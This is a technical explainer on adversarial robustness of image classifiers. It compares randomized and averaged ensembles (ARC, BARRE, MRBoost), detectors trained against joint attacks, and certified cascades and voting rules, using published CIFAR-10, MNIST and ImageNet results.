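Expected-loss PGD selects the perturbation that fools the fragile classifier, although it succeeds a ninth as often as the alternative. Something like this probably happened with the ResNet-20 pair. When the first classifier had a weight of 0.8 or more, attacking it alone worked better than any version of PGD adapted to the pair. Pinot and colleagues averaged the networks' outputs in their PGD attack, while Dbouk and Shanbhag averaged the losses, but the choice made little or no difference in the re-test.

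### How ARC attacks the pair

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, evaluates each perturbation by the pair's expected accuracy. When the two classifiers have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected accuracy on one input can only be 1, 0.9, 0.1 or 0. Expected accuracy therefore changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so ARC takes its directions from the individual classifiers.

1. Start with the classifier that has the largest weight, and approximate it by a linear one around the current image.
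2. Estimate the distance to the boundary with each other class, by dividing the gap between the two scores by the size of that gap's gradient. Choose the nearest boundary.
3. Add a step towards that boundary to the perturbation found so far in the round. Make the step large enough to cross the boundary if it is within reach, then scale the result back to the permitted size.
4. Run the real classifiers on the altered image. Keep the change if expected accuracy has not risen, and discard it otherwise.
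5. Move on to the next classifier, starting from whatever survived step 4.

Suppose ARC has fooled the first classifier, so that expected accuracy is 0.1. It then tries a step against the second. If both classifiers are now wrong, accuracy falls to 0 and ARC keeps the step. If the step fools the second but makes the first correct again, accuracy rises to 0.9 and ARC discards it.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers with two classes, ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists and every member classifies the original input correctly. The proof does not guarantee that ARC finds the *best* perturbation, and it does not extend to deep networks, so an accuracy measured with ARC is still only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

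### The results of the re-test

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained new pairs of classifiers by Boosted Adversarial Training. For each pair, they chose the weights on the two classifiers that did best under expected-loss PGD, and the first classifier's weight was about 0.9 every time. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. The first five rows are for CIFAR-10.

| Network or dataset | Single model, PGD | Pair, expected-loss PGD | Pair, ARC |
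|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the pair appears to beat the single model by more than eight points under the old attack but does worse than it under ARC. With ResNet-20, an apparent gain of about 15 points becomes a loss of about five.

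The five-point loss somewhat overstates the harm from adding the second classifier, because ARC is also slightly stronger than PGD against a single network. The first ResNet-20 alone had 42.36% accuracy under ARC, so adding the second lowered accuracy by less than two points. There was still no reason to add it, because when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often each classifier was used, accuracy under ARC was highest with the first used every time.

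### The 50% limit

Running ordinary PGD against each classifier separately would have exposed the error without ARC. The second ResNet-20 was slightly more accurate than the first on clean images (77.64% versus 75.96%), but its accuracy fell to 0.00% under PGD aimed directly at it. Its adversarial risk was therefore 1, and the first classifier's was at least 0.54.

The pair's risk is then at least min{½ × 1, 0.54} = 0.50, by the bound for two classifiers. Its robust accuracy cannot exceed 50% for any choice of weights, so the reported 61.10% was impossible.

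Counting inputs gives the same result. Out of 100 test images, the attacker can fool the second classifier on all 100 and the first on 54. If the system picks each classifier with equal probability, an attacker who always targets the second succeeds on 50 images on average. If the system picks the second more often, the same attack succeeds on more images.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the attacker does better by targeting the first classifier wherever possible, which gives 0.9 × 54 = 48.6 expected successes. Targeting the second on the other 46 images adds 0.1 × 46 = 4.6, for a total of 53.2. The pair's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 47%, about 14 points lower than the estimate from expected-loss PGD. This calculation assumes that no perturbation fools both classifiers, so the true accuracy could be lower.

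The 55% that Pinot and colleagues originally reported is doubtful for the same reason. Their first classifier scored 46% under attack, so it was wrong on the other 54% of images. If their second classifier was as fragile as the ones in the re-test, then with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the pair could score at most 0.8 × 46 + 0.2 × 54 = 47.6%.

One of ARC's results, on SVHN, exceeds the bound. When ARC attacked each classifier alone, the first kept 49.01% accuracy and the second 0.00%. A pair of these classifiers cannot exceed 50% under attack, but the reported accuracy under ARC is 52.01%. Either ARC missed some perturbations or one of the numbers is wrong.

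### Resisting another network's attacks is not enough

In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, the second classifier was very good at classifying the first classifier's adversarial examples. But some other perturbation might still fool both.

One test used three ResNet-20s trained with DVERGE, a method meant to give the members of an ensemble different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples computed against the others but failed completely on those computed against itself. When one of the three was chosen at random, accuracy was 43.36% under the expected-loss PGD attack and 14.88% under the ARC attack.

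If at least one of the three networks classifies an image correctly, the expected accuracy on that image is at least a third. The average accuracy was 14.88%, so all three networks must have been wrong at once on at least 55% of the images. Perturbations that fooled all three were therefore common, even though examples computed on one network rarely fooled the others. An attack on a single network does not search for perturbations that also fool the rest.

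### What survives of the theoretical argument

The theorem of Pinot and colleagues holds under its own assumptions, and the re-test does not refute it. They wrote that it ensures the pair is at least as good as its first classifier, but it does so only for an exact best reply, in a two-class problem, against an attacker who is penalized for every change. The trained pairs met none of these conditions, so the theorem does not cover them, and under ARC most did worse than their first classifier alone.

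A random pair can still help when the attacker can fool each classifier on many of the same inputs but rarely with the same perturbation, which is the condition in the two-classifier theorem. Making both classifiers robust is not enough to meet this condition. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight CIFAR-10 networks independently with PGD, each about 62% robust under a different limit on the perturbation, and drew one at random for each input. This improved robustness by less than three percentage points over a single network.

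Other kinds of randomness have stronger theoretical support. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, added random noise to the input of a single network and proved lower bounds on its accuracy under attack. These bounds hold even if no one finds the best attack, but they don't show whether a second classifier helps.

Training on stored examples fails in a random pair because the second classifier gains no robustness of its own. To make the second classifier more robust, the trainer has to compute new attacks as that classifier's weights change, which loses most of the computational saving. If the trainer also takes the first classifier into account when computing those attacks, as in a later method called BARRE, the second can learn to resist perturbations that would fool both.

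## Training the second classifier on attacks against both

Instead of storing adversarial examples, the trainer can compute new ones at every update, against the frozen first classifier and the current second one together, and then change only the second. Write A for the loss that the attacker tries to raise, which depends on both classifiers. For each training input x with label y, the trainer looks for

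δ*(x) = the permitted δ that maximises A(θ₁, θ₂, x + δ, y)

and then solves

minimise over θ₂: the average over (x, y) of L(θ₂, x + δ*(x), y).

The right choice of A depends on how the system combines the classifiers. If it uses the first classifier with probability q and the second otherwise, A is the expected loss, q · L(θ₁, x + δ, y) + (1 − q) · L(θ₂, x + δ, y). Once δ is fixed, only the second term depends on θ₂, so any step that lowers the second classifier's loss also lowers the pair's expected loss. Training the second classifier this way is ordinary adversarial training of the pair with the first classifier's weights fixed.

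In pseudocode, with a K-step attack:

```
start θ₂ from a copy of θ₁ or from random weights
for each batch (x, y):
    δ ← random point within the budget
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of A(θ₁, θ₂, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε)
    θ₂ ← θ₂ − learning rate · gradient of L(θ₂, x + δ, y) with respect to θ₂
```

Each attack step needs one forward-and-backward pass through each network, so a K-step attack takes 2K passes, and the weight update takes one more. The table compares the methods for two networks of the same size, a 20-step attack and 200 epochs.

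| The second classifier trains on | Passes per image in each epoch | Total passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks on the first | 1, after a single attack of K passes | 220 |
| New attacks on itself | K + 1 | 4,200 |
| New attacks on both | 2K + 1 | 8,200 |

The joint attack takes about 37 times as much compute as the stored one and twice as much as an attack that ignores the first classifier. The extra compute is justified only if training on the joint attack gives better robustness than training the second classifier to be robust independently of the first.

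### How BARRE builds a set

BARRE (Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles) applies this idea to sets of any size. Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed it in the same paper as their theorem on randomized pairs.

1. Train the first classifier by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Copy the newest member's weights into a new member, and give all members equal odds of being drawn.
3. For each batch, attack the whole set under the current odds, and update only the newest member.
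4. Every ten epochs, recompute the odds.
5. After 100 epochs, freeze the member and return to step 2.

The attack in step 3 is a version of expected-loss PGD from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*. It averages the probabilities that the members give to the correct class, and then takes the loss of that average. This limits how far one very confident mistake can mislead the attack. Take the earlier example of a robust and a fragile classifier, drawn with odds of 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability of the correct class is 0.42 after the perturbation that fools the robust classifier and 0.55 after the one that fools the fragile one. The attack therefore prefers the first perturbation, which is the better choice, whereas averaging the losses led to the second. With this change, Zhang and colleagues cut the accuracy of a pair trained on stored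 examples from 60.72% to 37.37%. A single adversarially trained network of the same design scored 45.08%. (BARRE does not train against the stronger ARC attack, because sets trained that way were less robust on test images.)

Step 4 is fairly easy because the risk of a fixed set of classifiers is a convex function of the odds, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The risk is convex because the attacker's best chance of success on each image is the largest of a few sums of the odds. For two classifiers, the trainer only has to compare equal odds with using either one alone. For three, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that it is enough to check ten sets of odds, such as ½, ¼ and ¼.

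For larger sets of classifiers, the trainer attacks every training image, counts each member's errors, and shifts probability away from the members that made more errors. Suppose four members have probabilities of 0.25 each and error rates of 60%, 60%, 60% and 80%. With a step size of 0.1, the trainer subtracts 0.06 from the first three probabilities and 0.08 from the last, then adds 0.065 to all four so that they sum to one. The new probabilities are 0.255, 0.255, 0.255 and 0.235. Ten such rounds every ten epochs require as many attacks as the training itself.

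One option is always to use the first classifier every time, so the chosen odds can never make the set worse than that classifier alone. This guarantee applies to the training images, not necessarily to new ones, and assumes that the attack finds the worst perturbations.

### Why the attack has to include the new member

If the attack covered only the frozen members, the new one would be as fragile as the second classifiers in Boosted Adversarial Training.

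How robust does each new member need to be? Dbouk and Shanbhag derive a rule of thumb from the best possible case, in which no perturbation ever fools two members. If η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … are the members' adversarial risks in increasing order, a set of m members with equal odds then has a risk of η_m/m. One more member brings this to η_{m+1}/(m + 1), which is no worse as long as

η_{m+1} ≤ (1 + 1/m) · η_m.

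The second classifier may therefore have up to twice the risk of the first, the third up to one and a half times the risk of the second, and so on. Only the limit for the second classifier is necessary, so a later classifier that exceeds its limit might still help.

The rule excludes very little at the robustness that small networks reach on CIFAR-10. The first ResNet-20 in BARRE had a risk of 0.58, and twice that is more than 1, so even a second classifier with zero robust accuracy would satisfy the rule. The later members stayed far inside their limits, with robust accuracies of 41.18%, 39.87%, 39.07% and 37.01%, compared with 41.99% for the first. The risk never rose by more than 4% from one member to the next.

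With these risks, the set could at best have a risk of 0.63/5 = 0.126, or about 87% robust accuracy. It actually reached 47.35%, because the attacker can usually find one perturbation that fools several members.

The two-classifier theorem gives a rough estimate of how common this is. BARRE's first two ResNet-20s had risks of 0.580 and 0.588, and the pair had 44.38% robust accuracy, a risk of 0.556. Solving ½(0.580 + 0.588 − p) = 0.556 gives p ≈ 0.056, so the attacker could fool either classifier, but not both at once, on only about 6% of the images, and the pair's whole advantage comes from those images.

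### How much joint training adds

Some of BARRE's improvement comes simply from having five classifiers instead of one. To measure that part, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained sets of networks independently, each against attacks on itself. They also tested networks trained by MRBoost, Zhang and colleagues' method for networks whose outputs are averaged, but drew one at random for each image instead of averaging their outputs. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 under ARC. Each set has five networks for ResNet-20 and MobileNetV1, and four for ResNet-18.

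| Network and dataset | One model | Independent set | MRBoost members at random | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.04% | 21.11% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-100 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 25.95% | 27.53% |
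| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 25.65% | 26.93% |

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, BARRE gains 5.4 points over one model. Independent training accounts for 3.8 of those points, and joint training adds the other 1.6. Across the six rows, independent training accounts for 56% to 93% of BARRE's gain, and joint training adds 0.2 to 1.8 points. A difference of 0.2 points is about 20 of the 10,000 test images.

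The members' individual scores show where the extra 1.6 points come from. If the system picks each member with equal probability and the attacker can always fool every vulnerable member with a single perturbation, the set's robust accuracy equals the average of its members' robust accuracies. Any excess over that average comes from images where the attacker has to choose which members to fool, or where the attack missed a perturbation that works against several members.

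| Five ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | Average of the members | Drawn at random | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 42.1% | 45.8% | 3.7 |
| MRBoost | 39.6% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| BARRE | 39.8% | 47.4% | 7.5 |

Joint attacks doubled the excess, so they made the members' weaknesses more different. But they reduced the members' average robustness by 2.3 points, which cancelled more than half of the benefit. Joint training also did better on clean images, with BARRE's set classifying 76.3% correctly, compared with 73.9% for the independent set.

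The comparison also favours BARRE in two ways. First, BARRE used more computation. With a ten-step attack and 100 epochs per member, five BARRE members need about 15,500 passes per image, not counting the search for the odds, while five independent networks need 5,500. Second, each BARRE member starts from the previous one's weights, so the fifth has effectively had 500 epochs of training. The comparison did not include independent networks trained with the same total budget, for example a larger number of them.

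The ranking also depends on the evaluation attack. Under expected-loss PGD, the three kinds of ResNet-18 set were practically tied on CIFAR-10, at 54.50%, 54.51% and 54.52%. They separated only under a new version of ARC, which visits the members in random order so that it does not favour the first. This version was the strongest attack tried, but the same researchers designed both it and BARRE, and a stronger attack could narrow or reverse differences of a few tenths of a point.

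### MRBoost and the margin

MRBoost also trains one network at a time against attacks on the whole set, but its theory starts from voting. The margin on an image is the share of votes for the correct class minus the largest share for any other class. If three of five classifiers say "truck" and two say "cat", the margin for a truck is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues look for the weighting of classifiers that maximises the smallest margin over all training images and all permitted perturbations:

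maximise over the weights Q: the minimum over (x, y), δ and wrong classes y′ of [ share of votes for y at x + δ − share of votes for y′ at x + δ ].

If this minimum is above zero, no permitted perturbation of any training image can change the majority vote.

With two classes, the trainer can reach full robustness on the training set without any individually robust classifier, as long as for every way of weighting the perturbed training images, some available classifier gets slightly more than half of the weight right. Zhang and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient, and that no other boosting method can guarantee full robustness on the training set under a weaker one. RobBoost, an earlier method by Jacob Abernethy and others, has a stricter condition because it needs classifiers that often withstand all perturbations of an image at once.

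The theoretical algorithm gives more weight to perturbations that fooled more of the earlier classifiers, and trains each new classifier on that weighted mixture. After T rounds, the gap between the set's smallest margin and the best possible one is below a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T but grows with the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR image and five rounds, the bound is in the thousands. Two margins can never differ by more than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing about sets that anyone would train in practice. It helps explain why the method might work, but only on the training images.

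The practical version replaces the weighted mixture with one PGD perturbation per image, computed on the sum of all members' scores. In the theory, the attack covers only the earlier members, but Zhang and colleagues also included the new member because this made training more stable and faster to converge. BARRE uses the same design for a different reason. They also changed the loss to explicitly lower the wrong classes' scores as well as raise the correct class's score. On a single ResNet-18, the new loss alone raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.95% to 51.86%.

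Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18 as the base network and grew the ensemble from one member to five. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 51.92% to 52.97%, 53.62%, 54.26% and then 54.42%. The first added member raised it by 1.05 points and the last by only 0.16. Accuracy on clean images rose from 81.34% to 86.16%.

MRBoost's drawback is that it runs every image through all its members to average their scores, while a randomized ensemble runs only one. Four averaged ResNet-20s need 324 million arithmetic operations per image, compared with 81 million for four in a BARRE set. Their robust accuracies under ARC were nearly the same, at 46.34% and 46.44%, and on the two other networks the difference was 0.02 points. With two members, averaging had a robust accuracy 0.2 to 0.3 points higher. Both methods need the same memory because they store all their members.

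Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a single larger network with ordinary adversarial training can match MRBoost in both robustness and computation. This is a serious objection to using extra computation to average classifiers. It is a weaker objection to choosing one at random, which adds robustness without increasing the computation needed for each answer.

A set of networks built for one combination rule can also work poorly with another. The fifth MobileNetV1 in the MRBoost set had only 33.4% robust accuracy by itself. It may still help when the networks' outputs are averaged, but when the system draws one network at random, the best probability of drawing that one was zero.

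### Detectors beside a frozen classifier

The second classifier can also be a detector. Metzen and colleagues compared stored and joint attacks for training one, several years before BARRE.

Their first detector trained on stored attacks against the frozen CIFAR-10 classifier. For the second, they recomputed the attacks for every batch against both networks, altering each image with probability one half. They drew the weight σ, which sets how strongly the attack targets the detector, at random between 0 and 1, so that training would cover every balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. They had worried that the attacker and detector might keep adapting to each other without settling, but training converged without much tuning.

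They then attacked both networks jointly, with changes of at most one brightness step out of 255. Against the detector trained on stored examples, some values of σ brought detection accuracy close to 50%, the level of guessing, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. The detector trained on joint attacks stayed above 70% for every σ they tried. This is a clear improvement, but the protection is still modest. Half of the test images were clean, so a detector that caught only half of the attacks and raised false alarms on 10% of the clean ones would also score 70%.

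Later attacks easily defeated detectors that had not trained on joint attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports an attack that completely defeated Metzen's design. The attacker had to increase the average perturbation size by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227 in Euclidean distance, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals. However, this experiment used a detector trained on stored examples, so it provides little evidence about the jointly trained one.

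Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) defeated four more published detectors in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Their selective and orthogonal attacks reduced the accuracy of all four protected classifiers to 0%, and the detectors did worse than guessing. The designers of one defence had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded every time with the same budget.

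Lapid and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on these stronger attacks would be robust, using a method called RADAR. They froze an ordinary classifier, trained a detector on PGD examples, and then trained the detector for another 20 epochs on orthogonal attacks against both networks. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

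| Average over six detectors, CIFAR-10 | Before joint training | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, PGD on the classifier only | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AUC, orthogonal attack on both | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| AUC, selective attack on both | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Success of the orthogonal attack, with 5% false alarms | 84% | 1% |

Before joint training, the detectors were perfect against attacks aimed only at the classifier. They did far worse than guessing when the attacks also targeted them, because they rated the attacked images as more harmless than clean ones. After joint training, they caught nearly all the attacks. Results were similar on images of house numbers and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

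These results are much better than Metzen's, but they call for caution. The main tests used the attack from training and its close relative. The budget was also 16/255, sixteen times Metzen's, and large perturbations are easier to detect. When Lapid and colleagues tried smaller budgets, detection got worse and the orthogonal attack succeeded up to 17% of the time. An attacker can make smaller changes than the budget allows, and these may well be enough to fool the classifier behind the detector, which had no robustness of its own.

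Lapid and colleagues also observed that after joint training, the attacker's loss levelled off within a few steps at a much higher value than before. They took this as a sign of resilience, but it could equally indicate gradient masking. An attack computed on a separately trained copy of the detector would help distinguish them, because it does not rely on the defended detector's gradients.

A similar doubt applies to *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), which reports an AUC of at least 0.999 on CIFAR-100 against PGD aimed at the classifier and detector together. Its detector takes the classifier's internal activations as input and was trained on examples from an attack with seven steps of 0.007 each. A pixel could therefore move by at most 0.049 from its starting point, although the budget was 0.125. It would be surprising if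 training against such a weak attack gave nearly perfect protection against an attacker who targets both networks. Until someone outside the project attacks these detectors, Metzen's 70% seems a more believable estimate of what joint training achieves than 99%.

### Training in sequence or at the same time

The trainer could also update both classifiers together. In principle, this can only help on the training set, because any pair of classifiers that sequential training can reach is also available to joint training. If sequential training does better in practice, the reason must be how the optimisation proceeds or how well the result generalises to new images.

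Zhang and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of training order. They trained five ResNet-18s at once, as a single wide model with averaged outputs, and got 51.73% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-152 with slightly more parameters reached 52.32%. Five ResNet-18s trained in sequence by MRBoost reached 54.42%, 2.7 points higher than the wide model.

Some of this lead comes from MRBoost's new loss, which adds about 0.9 points on a single network, and from starting its members from one another's weights, which added 0.3. RobBoost allows the fairest comparison because it trains in sequence but uses the same ordinary loss on the averaged output as the wide model. When every RobBoost member started from random weights, the set reached 52.92% robust accuracy, 1.2 points more than the wide model, but its accuracy on clean images was 1.2 points lower, at 81.44%. With the same loss, training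 in sequence improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy, so neither method is clearly better. MRBoost beat the wide model on both measures, but a wide model trained with the new loss might have closed part of the gap.

Training two networks at the same time does little to protect them from direct attacks if neither trains on attacks against itself. Liao (2018), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Training*, trained two networks to estimate a person's age group from a photograph, each on one-step adversarial examples computed on the other. One network's accuracy on the other's adversarial examples rose from 35.4% to 52.4%, close to its 56.3% on clean images. Under direct attack, their accuracies rose only from 4.3% to 7.2% and from 8.8% to 12.6%. As Liao notes, freezing one network turns the method into ensemble adversarial training without examples computed on the network being trained. That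 version has the same weakness because it also leaves direct attacks out of training.

Simultaneous training also has to store gradients and optimiser state for the weights of every network, while sequential training stores them only for the newest. In sequential training, the joint attack still has to run through all the frozen networks, so epochs take longer with each network added, and the total training time grows roughly with the square of the number of networks. Zhang and colleagues describe the running time as growing in proportion to that number, which fits a single epoch but not the whole sequence.

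Sequential training also leaves the first classifier unchanged. If a better attack makes the second useless, the operator can return to the first and lose only the computation used to train the second. Simultaneous training may not leave this option, since either network may be weak without the other.

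## Training later classifiers on inputs the earlier ones cannot certify

BARRE and MRBoost use an attack to find the second classifier's training examples, so their robustness figures are only as reliable as the attacks used to test them. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every permitted change to the input. In their 2018 work on provable defences, Wong and colleagues built cascades that use certificates to select both the training images for each classifier and the classifier that makes the prediction.

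Their certifier uses margins, each of which is the predicted label's score minus another label's score. The label is safe if every margin stays above zero for all changes within the budget. Finding each margin's exact minimum is too slow for a large network, so the certifier replaces each ReLU unit with a simpler and larger set of possible outputs. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The larger set includes everything the real unit could output, so the minimum over it can't be higher than the true one. If this lower bound is above zero for every other label, the certifier has proved that no change within the budget can alter the label.

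Training computes the loss from these bounds instead of the network's ordinary outputs, so reducing the loss tends to make more images certifiable.

1. Train a classifier on all the training images, using the bounds.
2. Remove the images that it certifies.
3. Train a new classifier on the images that are left, and repeat.
4. At test time, run the classifiers in order and return the first certified label.

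Wong and colleagues did this because the bounds also restrict what a network can learn. For a two-layer network, the bound contains the term ε · ‖W₁D₁W₂‖₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weights and D₁ comes from the simplified ReLU units. This term penalises large weights, so training often sets many of them to exactly zero, and a larger network then leaves much of its capacity unused. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, going from 2.5 million to 4.2 million parameters and adding residual connections reduced the provable error only from 46.59% to 46.11%. A new network trained on the leftover images has its whole capacity available for them.

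The results looked very good. In the table, robust error is the share of test images without a certificate for the correct label, and ordinary error is the share misclassified when there is no attack.

| CIFAR-10 network and budget | Robust error, single | Robust error, cascade | Ordinary error, single | Ordinary error, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2/255 | 52.75% | 39.35% | 38.91% | 39.35% |
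| Large, 2/255 | 46.59% | 38.84% | 31.28% | 36.08% |
| Residual, 2/255 | 46.11% | 36.41% | 31.72% | 35.93% |
| Residual, 8/255 | 78.22% | 70.95% | 71.33% | 70.77% |

In each cascade the two kinds of error are almost equal, because nearly every correct answer comes with a certificate. At 2/255, this made the cascades worse on ordinary images. The single residual network classified 68.28% of images correctly but could certify only 53.89%. If it was also the first network in the cascade, its correct but uncertified answers on another 14.39% were discarded, and those images went on to later networks. The later networks classified only 10.18% of all images correctly, so ordinary error rose by about four points.

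### Sound certificates, unsound cascade

The reported robust error rests on the assumption that a certificate from one classifier is also valid for the cascade. Mangal and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample of two classifiers and two nearby inputs.

In an invented example, the inputs are points on a line, and the attacker can move a point by at most 1. Both classifiers answer "truck" below a boundary and "cat" above it, but the first classifier's boundary is at −0.5 and the second's is at 1.2. Each classifier certifies its answer only when the input is more than 1 away from its own boundary, so both certifiers are sound.

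| | At the point 0 | At the point 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | "cat", no certificate (boundary 0.5 away) | "cat", certified (boundary 1.3 away) |
| Second classifier | "truck", certified (boundary 1.2 away) | "truck", no certificate (boundary 0.4 away) |
| Cascade | "truck", certified | "cat", certified |

At 0, the first classifier cannot certify a label, so the cascade returns the second one's certified "truck". The attacker moves the point to 0.8, where the first classifier can certify "cat", so the cascade returns "cat" without running the second classifier. The distance between the two points is within the attacker's budget, so the cascade's certificates contradict each other.

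Neither classifier changed its label between the two points. A certificate guarantees that a classifier's label stays the same within the budget, but not that the classifier will still have a certificate after the input moves. The cascade chooses between classifiers by checking for certificates, so its choice is not guaranteed to stay the same within the budget.

The example also works in the other direction, where a valid guarantee from the first classifier does not protect the input. Suppose the input starts at 0.8 and is a cat. The first classifier certifies "cat" there, and the attacker moves the point to 0. The first classifier still answers "cat" at 0 but can no longer certify that answer, so the second classifier decides and certifies "truck".

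An attacker can therefore either get an earlier classifier to certify a wrong label, or prevent the deciding classifier from certifying its label so that the input passes to a later one. The first is possible only if the earlier classifier already mislabels the original input, because its certificate at the perturbed input guarantees the same label for every input within the attack budget, including the original.

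### How far the cascades fell

Mangal and colleagues attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released, using 100 PGD steps and smooth substitutes for the certification tests. When no classifier has a certificate, the version they attacked returns the last classifier's label, whereas the original pseudocode returns "no certificate". The original rule prevents some attacks, but not the counterexample, because the cascade has a certificate at both points.

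The table gives the share of test images that each system classified correctly and, in the first two columns, also certified. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits, and its budgets are fractions of the brightness range. The figures come from the released models, so they differ slightly from the original paper's.

| Network and budget | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
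|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST small, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST large, 0.3 | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10 small, 2/255 | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% |
| CIFAR-10 large, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10 small, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

In the first row, the first of the six networks classified 98.96% of clean digits correctly, so the attacker could make it certify a wrong label on at most about 1% of them. Yet the attack defeated the cascade on about 85% of the test images. Nearly all of these successes must have come from preventing the first network from certifying, which left the decision to a later one. The later networks had trained on the few digits that earlier ones could not certify, and were probably poor at classifying the rest. The first network alone had a proven robust accuracy of 95.54%. Adding the other five raised the claimed figure by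 less than a point but lowered the actual one to at most 11.17%.

The attacks did much less damage on CIFAR-10. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network. Their results show this in seven of the eight MNIST comparisons, including those with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, but in none of the seven CIFAR-10 comparisons.

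This doesn't mean the CIFAR-10 cascades were better than single networks. The small cascade's 50.13% at 2/255 is only an upper limit on what a sound certifier could prove, because an attack can miss errors. That rules out the claimed 56.65%, but the cascade's true robust accuracy could be well below 50%. The single network's certified 46.43% is a lower limit, so the two figures don't show which system is more robust.

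The share of images that a certifier can prove robust may be far below the accuracy under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks for perturbations of up to 2/255. One had ordinary adversarial training and kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a modern verifier certified none of the ten images tried, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. The other, trained for certification, kept 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 65.08% of images.

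Mangal and colleagues did not attack the residual cascade, which had a reported robust error of 36.41%, because the released files contained only one of its networks. That figure is still unproven, since it relies on the same faulty rule. The improvement in provable error on CIFAR-10 is therefore from 80% to the single residual network's 46.1%, rather than to 36.4%.

### Voting with certificates

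Mangal and colleagues also proposed a rule that is sound whenever the individual certifiers are. Each classifier has a fixed number of votes, and the label with the most votes wins. The system certifies the winning label only if

certified votes for it > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one other label.

An attack within the budget can't change a certified classifier's vote. In the worst case, it moves every uncertified vote to the same rival label, and the condition ensures that the winner still has more votes. Suppose that, of five classifiers with equal votes, three certify "truck", one certifies "cat" and one answers "cat" without a certificate. Then 3 > 1 + 1, so the ensemble's certificate is valid. If one of the "truck" classifiers loses its certificate, the condition becomes 2 > 2 + 1 and fails.

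The voting rule cannot help when there are only two classifiers. If both have the same number of votes, the system certifies a label only when both do, which is stricter than using either one alone. If one has more votes, the system certifies exactly what that classifier certifies. To help, voting needs at least three classifiers whose certificates overlap in the right way. In a hypothetical example from Mangal and colleagues, three classifiers each certify 50 of 100 images correctly, and exactly two of them certify each of 75 images, so the vote certifies all 75.

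Real classifiers fell far short of this. On the small CIFAR-10 cascade at 2/255, voting with equal weights certified only 18.58% of images correctly, compared with 46.43% for the best single network. This is partly because cascade training makes each network specialise in images that the earlier ones could not certify, so there is little overlap in the images they can certify. When Mangal and colleagues learned each network's share of the votes from data, one network usually received over 99%, and the result was the same as using that network alone.

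They also trained three networks independently on all the images. These overlapped too much, and equal votes certified 43.48% of images. In 23 comparisons covering both kinds of training, neither equal nor learned votes certified more images than the best single network.

### Boosting barely robust learners

*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) gives the best theoretical case for a cascade. It starts with a learner that makes few ordinary errors but is robust on only a small share β of inputs, say 10%. It proves that a cascade of such classifiers can be robust on almost all inputs if each classifier is robust on its share at twice the attacker's budget.

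Their cascade resembles that of Wong and colleagues. Each classifier answers only if it gives the same label to every point within ε of the input it receives, and otherwise abstains. Each new classifier trains on inputs where the attacker can force all the earlier ones to abstain. If every classifier is robust on a share β of the inputs left to it, at most (1 − β)^T of all inputs remain uncovered after T rounds. The total robust error is then at most

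(ordinary error of each classifier)/β + (1 − β)^T.

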